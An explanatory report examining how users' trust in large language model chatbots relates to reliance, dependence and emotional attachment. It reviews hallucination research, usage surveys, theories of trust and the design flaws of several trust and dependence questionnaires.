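# How trust in large language models relates to reliance, dependence and attachment

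## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in response to text. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and many now ask them for advice about work, health, law and private life. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how much users trust and rely on these systems, and whether some users come to depend on them or grow attached to them. People who score high on a measure of one of these often score high on measures of the others, and researchers have not settled why.

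Ruth, an invented user, draws book covers. A publisher sends her a contract, and she pastes it into a chatbot to ask whether the contract lets the publisher reuse her rejected sketches. The reply is no. Ruth cannot check this and a mistake would cost her money, so her willingness to go by the reply is trust. Signing the contract because of the reply is reliance. Either can occur without the other. With an hour left before the deadline, she might sign because of the reply while half doubting it. She might also believe it fully and still call a lawyer.

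Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a rash, it suggests that a new washing powder is the cause, and she doesn't book a doctor's appointment. One such question is not a sign of dependence. If a year later she feels uneasy about treating a rash, or even sending an invoice, without first checking with the chatbot, that is closer to dependence, and it could persist even if she had come to think less of the answers.

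On Friday she quarrels with her partner about money, types out the whole argument to the chatbot at midnight and feels calmer. If she came to need such conversations to get through most evenings, she would be emotionally dependent on it. She would be attached if she formed a lasting bond with this particular chatbot and would grieve to lose it. Users differ a great deal in how attached they are. In written answers to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, one person said they would swap chatbots with "zero emotional response", while another wrote, "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me."

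### How a language model works, and why it errs

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. Engineers set those values by running the function over a large amount of text and adjusting them until it predicts well what comes next. In a second stage, called post-training, they adjust the values further using example conversations and graded answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of continuing a document. The model writes its reply one fragment at a time, choosing each from the fragments it calculates to be likely. This basic procedure doesn't look up answers, though many chatbots can also search the web.

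Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from OpenAI, traced the problem to both stages of training. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that its training text barely covers. The team's mathematical argument rests on the idea that producing valid statements is harder than sorting valid statements from invalid ones. They showed that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate when producing statements should be at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them. For facts like birthdays, if a fifth appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong, even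 when the text contains no errors.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only help. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses a date, but no chance if it says it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

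Models can also make errors when they have the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes models that answered the relevant factual questions correctly one at a time but made errors on tasks that required using those facts. Ruth's contract question is this kind of task. The text she pasted includes clause 9, so an error would more likely come from how the model combined that clause with the others.

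The newest models still make such errors, at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions in fields that include law, health and business. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. The most accurate model therefore need not be the one that most often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. These figures probably overstate the errors in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that were easy for models.

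Users have little to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the model writes both in the same confident tone. Numerical confidence scores drawn from the model help somewhat. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), these scores typically rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But using the scores to filter out errors also discards correct answers. In one scenario in the paper, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the correct answers.

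In the experiments behind *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Their judgements matched the model's real accuracy much less closely than its own confidence scores did, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated its accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw no explanations or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, and they warn against generalising. Still, people are likely to ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves.

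People can also struggle to tell accurate medical advice from inaccurate advice. Participants in *But it sounded confident* largely agreed about which accurate replies to accept, but some inaccurate ones also drew notable agreement. In an older poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, half of the people who used AI were not confident they could tell fact from fiction in a chatbot's answers.

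### How many people ask, and how many trust the answers

About half of US adults (49%) use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people from February. Their figures for particular uses look quite different depending on whether one counts users or everybody:

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all US adults |
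|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Other surveys give higher numbers. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in May that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week alone. Three months of growth is very unlikely to explain that gap, so differences in sampling and wording probably account for most of it. Wording also affects the figures for health use. When Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, gave people a list of eight specific reasons, 34% of adults said they used chatbots for at least one. A quarter of adults used chatbots to find out what was causing symptoms, as Ruth did.

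Estimates of emotional use vary even more. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classes 27% of adult internet users in the US as "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who has used a model for amusement, as two-thirds of the group had. Within that group, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships and 30% had used it to deal with legal matters. In Britain, eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* reported the government's AI Security Institute's finding that one in three people use AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, and 4% do so daily. Those uses are much broader than the "therapy" in the headline. Pillay (2026) used data from 70 countries and reported that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to it at least monthly for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal issues. Pew's 10% is the safest figure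 for emotional support among all American adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports twice that share for those under 30.

Survey estimates of trust depend heavily on who is asked. In a poll of 1,343 US adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. Of the Elon companion users, 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got, but only 31% had as much trust that their conversations were private. Among the people in Pew's February survey who avoid chatbots, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason.

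Many people use these systems without considering them highly accurate. In another Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated health chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient. People who use a chatbot may also check what it tells them. KFF found that 58% of those who took physical health questions to AI followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who took mental health questions to it.

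### Does trust reveal dependence, and does it matter?

This report asks whether a person's trust in a language model tells us how dependent on it they are or will become and, if so, whether that is a problem. Rainie and Anderson surveyed language model users, and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In addition, 73% said they followed AI recommendations at least sometimes, and 66% said they cross-checked answers against other sources. Some people must have said yes to both, so following a model's advice is not the same as giving up one's own judgment.

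Surveys can show whether trust and dependence occur together at a given time. Finding out whether trust comes first takes repeated measurement, and finding out whether it contributes to dependence takes an experiment. Harm is a separate question, because dependence can be harmless. Ruth could depend on a chatbot for invoices as she depends on a calculator and lose nothing by it, provided that the answers are good and she can manage when the service fails. The public leans towards worry about the emotional side, though this is opinion about harm and not a measurement of it. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports Pew figures in which 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help.

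### Correlations, coefficients and kinds of study

Most of the evidence comes as a few standard statistics, illustrated here with an invented survey. A researcher gives 200 chatbot users two questionnaires, one scoring trust from 0 to 10 and the other scoring dependence from 0 to 40. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the average, is about 2 points for trust and about 8 points for dependence.

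The **correlation**, written *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores line up. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose it is 0.4 here. Squaring it gives the **shared variance**, 0.16, which means that differences in trust go along with 16% of the variation in dependence. This doesn't mean that trust causes 16% of anyone's dependence. Trust scores would also improve predictions about individuals only slightly. If the researcher guessed the average dependence score for everyone, she would typically miss by 8 points. If she based each guess on the person's trust score, she would typically miss by about 7.3 (8 × √0.84).

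A regression expresses the same relation as a slope. The **unstandardised coefficient** is in the questionnaires' own points. Here it is 0.4 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1.6, so people who score one point higher on trust score on average 1.6 points higher on dependence. The **standardised coefficient**, often written β, is in standard deviations. With trust as the only predictor, it equals the correlation, 0.4. Researchers can roughly compare standardised coefficients from different questionnaires, but a slope of 1.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the scales are.

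Now the researcher adds hours of daily use, which correlate at 0.5 with trust and at 0.5 with dependence. **Controlling for** hours means comparing people who spend the same amount of time with the chatbot. The standardised coefficient for trust becomes (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2, and the unstandardised one falls to 0.8. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the correlations, but the interpretation is not. If something other than trust leads people to spend long hours, and those hours increase both trust and dependence, the lower figure is the right one. If trust leads people to spend more hours and the hours make them dependent, controlling for hours hides part of trust's effect.

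The percentages in KFF's poll imply a correlation of about 0.5 between trusting AI and using it for physical health, if each is coded as yes or no. Each would then account for about a quarter of the variance in the other. Trust may have made people more willing to try AI, or trying it may have led them to trust it. Something else, such as being comfortable with technology in general, could also have increased both.

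A cross-sectional survey, which measures people only once, can't separate these explanations. In such a survey, saying that trust "predicts" dependence means only that knowing one score improves a guess at the other. A longitudinal study, which measures the same people more than once, can show whether higher trust came before a rise in dependence. A researcher could measure everyone in January and again in June, then check whether people who were more trusting in January had become more dependent by June than others who started out equally dependent. A common cause could still explain the result. For example, loneliness might have raised trust before January and then deepened dependence in the spring.

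In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns people to groups by chance and might show half of them a record of the chatbot's successes to raise their trust. The groups will be alike in loneliness, age and everything else, apart from random differences that shrink as the groups grow. If dependence later differs between the groups by more than those random differences can explain, the record would have caused the gap. But the record might have affected dependence other than through trust, such as by showing people new uses for the chatbot.

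Few studies in this field have strong designs. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of people's engagement with conversational AI by how well each could establish the direction of causation. Sixteen provided lower-grade evidence, six provided moderate evidence, and none provided strong evidence of cause. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, without a fully reproducible search, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the finding that no study reached the top grade.

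## Trust, perceived trustworthiness and actual trustworthiness

Questionnaires with "trust" in the title measure different things, so interpreting a correlation between trust and dependence requires knowing what the questionnaires measured. Ruth's trust is her willingness to go by the chatbot's reply about her contract. She also thinks the chatbot is usually accurate and suspects that the company keeps whatever she pastes into it. Such opinions make up the chatbot's perceived trustworthiness. Its actual trustworthiness depends on how often it misreads contracts and what the company does with her files, regardless of what Ruth thinks.

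People's trust in a system can differ from its actual trustworthiness. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew still trusted the system and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

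### Willingness or attitude

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on it whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for the title of a half-remembered film has almost nothing to lose, so the request involves hardly any trust.

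Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring bad news. Similarly, users would be no more willing to rely on a chatbot because it predictably invented a legal citation in every answer.

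Lee and See place trust one step earlier. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Ruth believes that the chatbot read her last contract correctly, so she feels confident in it, decides to go by its answer and signs. On this account, her confidence is trust and her signing is reliance. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

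A willingness to be vulnerable is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See object that if researchers treat trust as an intention or a behaviour, they may confuse its effects with those of workload or of people's confidence in their own skill. For example, a bookkeeper who is quick at invoices may think well of a model but not want to hand them over to it. The objection is strongest against experiments that infer trust from what people do. In a survey, defining trust as a willingness or as an attitude probably leads to similar answers, because people asked whether they would act on a chatbot's advice are likely to answer from how confident they feel about it. The willingness definition has an advantage for research on advice because it includes risk, whereas people can feel warmly about a chatbot for years without risking anything on it.

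### Grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for judging another party trustworthy to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the skills that matter in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with its calculations but not with its most important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

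Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the company could damage the employee's career. A mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee might use a confided mistake in whatever way helps the company most. A serious lack of any one quality can therefore undermine trust. Some people also trust more readily than others, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence matters more as it develops. If trust in chatbots follows the same pattern, a person who has confided in one for a year may trust it for different reasons from someone who started last week.

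For machines, Lee and See replaced these qualities with performance, process and purpose, meaning what the machine does, how it works and why its designers built it. Users of language models often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so performance is hard for them to judge. They also can't follow the process by which a model produces an answer. The purpose is mixed, since a company can want its chatbot to help people and also want them to keep paying for it. Lee and See report that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of these three, and that trust in another party's motives is sturdier than trust in its performance alone.

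The distinction between cognitive and affective trust goes back to *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995). Cognitive trust rests on a reasoned assessment that someone is competent and reliable. Affective trust rests on an emotional bond and a sense that the other person genuinely cares. Among people who worked together, McAllister found a correlation of 0.63 between the two, so they shared about 40% of their variance. This link is strong, but people can still respect a colleague without feeling warmth, or like one without depending on their work. Similarly, someone who pastes contracts into a chatbot and someone who tells it about their quarrels might both report a lot of trust but mean different things by it.

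### Trusting and merely relying

Philosophers often use "trust" more narrowly than psychologists do. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. Relying on their habits, fears or self-interest is mere reliance, and only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. Baier's well-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours could use it as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

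On the usual view, Ruth relies on the language model, as she might rely on a calculator, rather than trusting it in this sense. She may be furious if the chatbot misreads clause 9, but the error would be a betrayal only if the model had some goodwill towards her and failed to act on it. Its kindly tone is weak evidence of goodwill, because a model could learn that tone from the example replies in its training whether or not it cared about anyone.

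However, a company that promises to keep conversations private has employees who can keep or break that promise, and a user who confides in the chatbot may be trusting those employees in Baier's full sense. People can also trust something that doesn't deserve it. The person who told the Elon researchers that AI was a buddy who wouldn't betray them seems to have had the attitude that Baier describes. If the model has no goodwill, that attitude is a mistake, but it could still affect how much the person confides and how they would feel if the service closed.

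Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties "perceived to act and react with volition". It therefore covers users who see a chatbot as a companion with a will of its own but, strictly, not users who see it as a tool. Lee and See's definition explicitly includes automation, so it covers both. In the psychologists' sense, then, people can and do trust language models. Whether a model could ever deserve trust in Baier's sense depends on whether it can have goodwill, which surveys of users cannot establish.

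### Two hard cases

Suppose a man acts on a chatbot's answers about tax but never types in his real name or income, because he doesn't believe the company's privacy promises. He trusts the chatbot's answers but doesn't trust it, or the company, to keep his information private. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which someone's trust differs between parts of a system. Such people are probably common, since the Elon companion users were also more likely to trust the information they got than the privacy of their conversations. A single overall trust score would hide this difference and be little help in predicting which questions the man would ask or what he would disclose.

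An accountant might rate a model as highly trustworthy but still check every figure it produces. Whether she trusts it depends on why she checks. If her firm requires the checks, she may be willing to file the figures without them. If she checks because she can't accept the risk of one wrong figure, she isn't willing to be vulnerable, so by Mayer and colleagues' definition she doesn't trust the model with this task. A researcher couldn't tell which is true by watching her work, and would have to ask what she would do if checking were impossible, or set up a task in which it was.

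### The PT-LLM-8 scale

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, aimed to measure how trustworthy users judge a model to be separately from how willing they are to rely on it. In their view, most earlier scales measured willingness to rely. They separated the two because people may keep using a system they consider untrustworthy if they have no alternative, and people who are slow to trust in general may avoid a system they recognise as trustworthy.

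PT-LLM-8 has one item for each of the eight dimensions in TrustLLM, a framework for assessing actual trustworthiness, with the wording adapted for users. TrustLLM's developers drew on more than 600 studies and tested 16 models on over 30 datasets. PT-LLM-8's developers replaced "machine ethics" with compliance with laws and regulations because they doubted that users could judge a model's ethics reliably.

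Respondents think of the model they use most and rate each statement from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), so totals run from 0 to 80. The sample consisted of 752 users in the United Kingdom with an average age of 29, who answered between March and August 2025. All of them used their main model almost daily, relied on it significantly, or both. The paper is a preprint, and Yankouskaya and colleagues do not appear to have published a journal version. Their average ratings were as follows:

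| What the respondent trusts the model to do | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Perform well across topics and situations | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Avoid harmful or dangerous content | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Explain clearly how it generates responses | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Use feedback to address errors and biases | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Give accurate and reliable information | 7.1 | 1.8 |
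| Give unbiased and fair responses | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Handle personal data securely | 5.9 | 2.7 |

These regular users rated their model's breadth higher than its accuracy, and they disagreed most about data security. Some of the ratings can't come from experience. People notice when a chatbot can handle a new topic, but few could check whether its answers comply with the law. Legal compliance still received the second-highest rating. None of the items covers benevolence, meaning whether the model or its makers have the user's interests at heart. This omission matters if people who confide in chatbots trust them mainly because they seem benevolent.

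Yankouskaya and colleagues used factor analysis to check whether a few underlying quantities could explain the correlations among the eight ratings. In half of the sample, the strongest factor accounted for 64% of the variance in the ratings, and the next for only about 8%. In the other half, a one-factor model fit acceptably on most measures. People who rated their model highly on one quality therefore tended to rate it highly on the rest, and the researchers recommend adding the eight ratings into one score.

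The score is also internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Alpha is a common measure of internal consistency that depends on the number of items and how strongly they correlate with each other. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised version is *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With eight items and an average correlation of 0.55, that gives 4.4 ÷ 4.85, or about 0.91.

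A high alpha doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered, because alpha would also be high if they rated everything according to a general liking for their chatbot. All eight statements are favourable and open with the same words, so a habit of giving high numbers could raise alpha too. Ratings for accuracy and for data security correlated at 0.66, among the strongest links between any two items, although a correct answer gives almost no information about where a company stores its files. A general impression of the chatbot seems the more likely explanation, though companies that build accurate models may also handle data well.

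The total can also hide the kind of split seen in the man with the tax questions. A user who gives 7 to every item scores 56, and so does one who gives 8 to seven items and 0 to data security. Both scores are close to the sample's average of about 57. Yankouskaya and colleagues therefore advise looking at single items as well as the total, though cautiously, because the items overlap so much.

### Who gave high ratings

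Yankouskaya and colleagues considered four features of people's use together. Help in personal life had the strongest link with high scores (standardised coefficient 0.31), followed by help at work (0.19) and how competent people thought they were at using the model (0.16). Frequency of use had the weakest link (0.07), which was not statistically significant. Together the four features accounted for 24% of the variation in scores.

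The unstandardised coefficients are about equal. One extra point on either the competence question or the question about help in personal life went with about 1.5 extra points on the scale. Help in personal life has the larger standardised coefficient because people's answers to that question varied about twice as much. Some found the model no use at all for recipes, personal emails or medical reports, and others found it a great help.

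Yankouskaya and colleagues conclude that merely using a model more often is unlikely to make people rate it as more trustworthy, but their evidence is weak. They recruited people who were already near-daily or reliant users, so frequency of use could vary only a little. They also controlled for how helpful people found the model, which may have hidden part of any link with frequency, since people who find a model helpful presumably use it more. A one-off survey also cannot show whether good results lead people to rate a model highly or a high opinion of the model leads them to judge its results more favorably.

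The 90 people who used voice, presumably nearly all alongside text, scored about 8 points higher than those who only typed. People who used their model on the move as well as at a desk scored about 4 points higher than those who used it only at a desk. Scores did not clearly differ by device. The researchers suggest that voice may make a model seem more responsive, but people who already like their chatbot may also be more willing to speak to it.

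Personality, self-esteem and confidence in one's own abilities together explained less, about 10% of the variation. Agreeable and conscientious people gave higher ratings, and extraverts gave slightly lower ones. The results show a clear positive link between confidence in one's own abilities and the scores. The researchers describe the two as unrelated in their discussion, but the results are the better guide.

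### "I trust my primary LLM will"

The wording of PT-LLM-8 undercuts its purpose. Yankouskaya and colleagues had argued that a judgement of a system's qualities and a willingness to rely on it need different measures. But their items about the system's qualities all use "trust", the word for that willingness. Respondents first read the question "To what extent do you trust your primary LLM?", and every item then begins "I trust my primary LLM will".

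The wording is partly defensible because, in English, "I trust the train will be on time" can mean little more than "I expect it will", and an expectation of accuracy is a judgement about a quality. Read that way, the items measure roughly what they should. But when people have just rated how much they trust a chatbot, that answer may influence their eight ratings, which might be one reason the ratings agree so closely. Statements such as "My main model gives accurate information" would avoid the problem. Researchers could ask people to rate these alongside statements of willingness, such as "I would act on its advice about something important without checking", and test whether the two kinds of statement measure different things. Until then, a link between PT-LLM-8 scores and dependence could reflect people's opinion of the model, their willingness to depend on it, or both.

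Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) also found existing measures inadequate, because these covered trust in technology generally or perceived trustworthiness. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, they developed a questionnaire to measure a user's current trust in an AI system's health advice.

### The Trust-In-LLMs Index

The Trust-In-LLMs Index applies McAllister's distinction between trust based on feeling and trust based on competence to language models. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) wrote four statements for each kind of trust, with answers from 1 to 5. They first tested the statements on GPT-4, which they told to answer as various invented Americans. Then, between May and August 2024, they surveyed 1,000 people in the United States. The main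 analysis covers the 521 who had ever used a language model.

Six statements remained, in two groups of three that the researchers named "closeness" and "reliance". The closeness statements are about feeling dismay if interactions with a model suddenly stopped, expecting it to respond caringly to worries about one's wellbeing, and spending a lot of time improving one's prompts. The reliance statements are about whether people can count on models not to make their job harder through careless work, whether they trust models more than other people, and whether they make the final decision themselves despite trusting the results overall.

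It is doubtful that "reliance" and "closeness" are separate factors. When De Duro and colleagues analysed the first half of the users, the two correlated at 0.77, and the researchers accepted them as distinct partly because this was below a usual limit of 0.85. In the second half the correlation was 0.94, or 88% shared variance, which is above that limit. This estimate corrects for measurement error, so it should be higher than the uncorrected correlation of 0.63 that McAllister reported for colleagues. Some of De Duro and colleagues' statistical checks also favoured a single factor. They kept two mainly because earlier theory distinguished two, and because a few links with other measures differed slightly. For example, people with more flexible thinking scored a little higher on reliance but not on closeness.

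The American users averaged 14.6 on the six statements, below the midpoint of 18 on a scale from 6 to 30, whereas the British users who answered PT-LLM-8 averaged well above the midpoint of that scale. This may be partly because the Americans answered a year earlier and included occasional users, but the six statements are also much harder to agree with. For example, few people would say they trust models more than they trust other people. The scores therefore don't show whether one country trusts language models more than the other. People who had never used a model averaged only 7.4, partly because a non-user can hardly claim to spend time improving prompts.

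De Duro and colleagues also concluded that misleading outputs are "not a key experience of cognitive trust", but they deny that this means people trust models regardless of errors. They say they dropped the statement "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations" because the other statements already carried the same information. That explanation is doubtful, since their own check for redundant statements had found none, and this one had stood out for fitting both groups about equally. In any case, people who agree with the statement are giving an opinion about models in general. The survey did not record how many false answers anyone had received, so it can't show how experience of errors affects trust.

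The name "reliance" causes more trouble, because in most research on automation reliance is behaviour, and none of the three statements in the group records whether a person used an answer. The accountant who checks every figure could strongly agree that the last word is always hers, and that would raise her "reliance" score. De Duro and colleagues suspected that many respondents had reacted to the first half of that statement, about trusting the results, and overlooked the second. A correlation between another trust scale and the Index's "reliance" would therefore be a correlation between two attitudes, and would not be evidence that trusting people act on more answers.

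"Closeness", by contrast, is too broad. It includes dismay at losing access to a chatbot, which is close to what researchers mean by dependence. If people who score high on "closeness" also score high on a dependence questionnaire, such as the 12-item LLM-D12, some of the correlation will come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

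## Reliance, dependence and attachment

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's answer or handing it a task, and Ruth's signing the contract is an example. A person depends on a system if they find it hard or distressing to do without it. Dependence is harder to observe than reliance, and even the person may not notice it until the service fails. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular other and is distressed when separated from them.

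Researchers don't always distinguish reliance from trust. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a questionnaire for measuring dependence on language models, describes reliance as "functional trust in a system" and cites Lee and See, although they distinguished the two. If reliance were a kind of trust, everyone who relied on a system would trust it by definition, and researchers could learn nothing about the link between them from a survey.

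"Over-reliance" also has two meanings. Yan uses it to mean accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny, so someone who copies down a train time without checking it might be over-relying even if the time is right. A narrower definition covers only cases where the output is wrong and the person's own judgement or a check would have done better. This definition suits experiments, where researchers know the right answers. It also avoids counting every unchecked answer as a mistake, which is useful because checking takes time and a train time may not be worth checking.

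### Does dependence have to be harmful?

In a synthesis of 51 peer-reviewed publications, Yan objects that researchers write about trust, reliance, attachment and addiction as if they were points on one continuum. Yan calls frequent or important use "engagement" and reserves "dependence" for evidence that people have lost control of their use or that it harms their lives. Repeatedly going back to a chatbot after deciding to stop would count as dependence, but daily use alone would not.

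Yan sorts the research by what people want from a chatbot and, separately, by how well they control their use of it. Yan first sorted it into practical, emotional and poorly controlled use, but these categories overlapped because people can lose control of either practical or emotional use. The change makes sense, though Yan based the new scheme on the same publications it organises and hasn't tested it on others.

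Yankouskaya and colleagues, who developed LLM-D12, hold that dependence need not be a dysfunction. They argue that people may benefit from leaning on a model for efficiency or emotional support, and that judging this by the criteria for addiction could label a sensible adaptation a disorder. But they also define "instrumental dependency", their term for task dependence, as a form of "overreliance". That word implies excess, so the definition is inconsistent with leaving open whether dependence is bad.

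Some of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that heavy use isn't a disorder, but the wording affects how people read the figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire. A reader using Yan's definition would conclude that three-quarters of the users had lost control or come to harm, which a questionnaire score alone can't establish.

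### Four cases

Suppose an insurer requires its staff to draft every letter with a language model. One clerk thinks the model is error-prone and rereads its drafts, but she uses it forty times a day, so she relies on it without trusting it. She doesn't depend on it, because she would be pleased if the firm dropped it tomorrow. After two years of correcting drafts, though, she might find it difficult to start a letter herself, and she would then depend on a model she still didn't trust.

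A man who has had a stroke knows what he wants to say but struggles to write it. He has been able to go back to work because a model turns the few words he types into an email. He could be called dependent in the LLM-D12 sense without implying that anything is wrong. Yan would not call him dependent, because the man has kept control and come to no harm. Yan's usage avoids labelling him with a word that suggests a disorder. However, he would be in trouble if the company withdrew the model or tripled its price, and people ordinarily call that dependence. It seems clearer to say that he depends on the model and to ask separately whether this harms him.

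A programmer who uses a model for six hours a day and doesn't think about it on holiday relies on it a great deal, but she isn't dependent on it if she could stop tomorrow. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes a similar point about emotional use, that the same number of hours can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in coping with distress. The programmer could be wrong about whether she can stop, so taking the model away for a fortnight of ordinary work would be a better test than asking her.

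Finally, a woman chats every evening with a companion app that muddles dates and invents film plots. She finds this funny and has never believed a fact it gave her. When the company closes the app, she is miserable for weeks. She was attached to the app, even though she would have rated its accuracy low on any questionnaire. She may have trusted it in McAllister's affective sense, by feeling that it cared about her. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* argues that attachment to conversational AI can form before users have thought about whether it is reliable, and can then make them more willing to accept its recommendations. This woman never became more willing, but if the argument is right about many other people, attachment sometimes leads to trust instead of following from it.

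One could distinguish her attachment from the man's dependence by offering each of them an equally capable replacement, which he would probably take gladly and she would probably not want. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion.

### How 26 statements became 12

LLM-D12 began as 26 statements on four themes: how personally relevant people find a model, one-sided social bonds with it, productivity, and over-reliance in making decisions. Respondents think of the model they use most and rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), with no neutral option. The developers tried the statements on 27 people and then, in March and April 2025, surveyed 526 language model users in the United Kingdom, whose average age was about 28.

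The team first checked whether people with higher overall scores were also more likely to agree with each statement, and dropped the seven statements that failed. They then ran a factor analysis on half of the sample and dropped seven more, three for fitting the emerging groups poorly and four mainly for overlapping too much with other statements. This left two groups of six statements, which the team named instrumental dependency and relationship dependency. A model with these two groups fitted the other half of the sample reasonably well.

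All seven statements that failed the first check were reversed, meaning that agreement counted towards a lower score. The original 26 included only one other reversed statement. The seven probably failed because people often misread reversed statements. Yankouskaya and colleagues offer another explanation. They note that several of the statements they dropped resemble symptoms of internet addiction, such as spending more time than intended, and take this as evidence that dependence on language models is a distinct pattern of behaviour.

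One statement began as "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned", but after the pilot the team reversed it to make it less confrontational. The reversed version did not make it into the final questionnaire, while an unreversed statement about losing track of time while using the model did. So the survey doesn't show that loss of control has no place in dependence on language models, because the team had mostly asked about it with reversed statements, which people answer badly.

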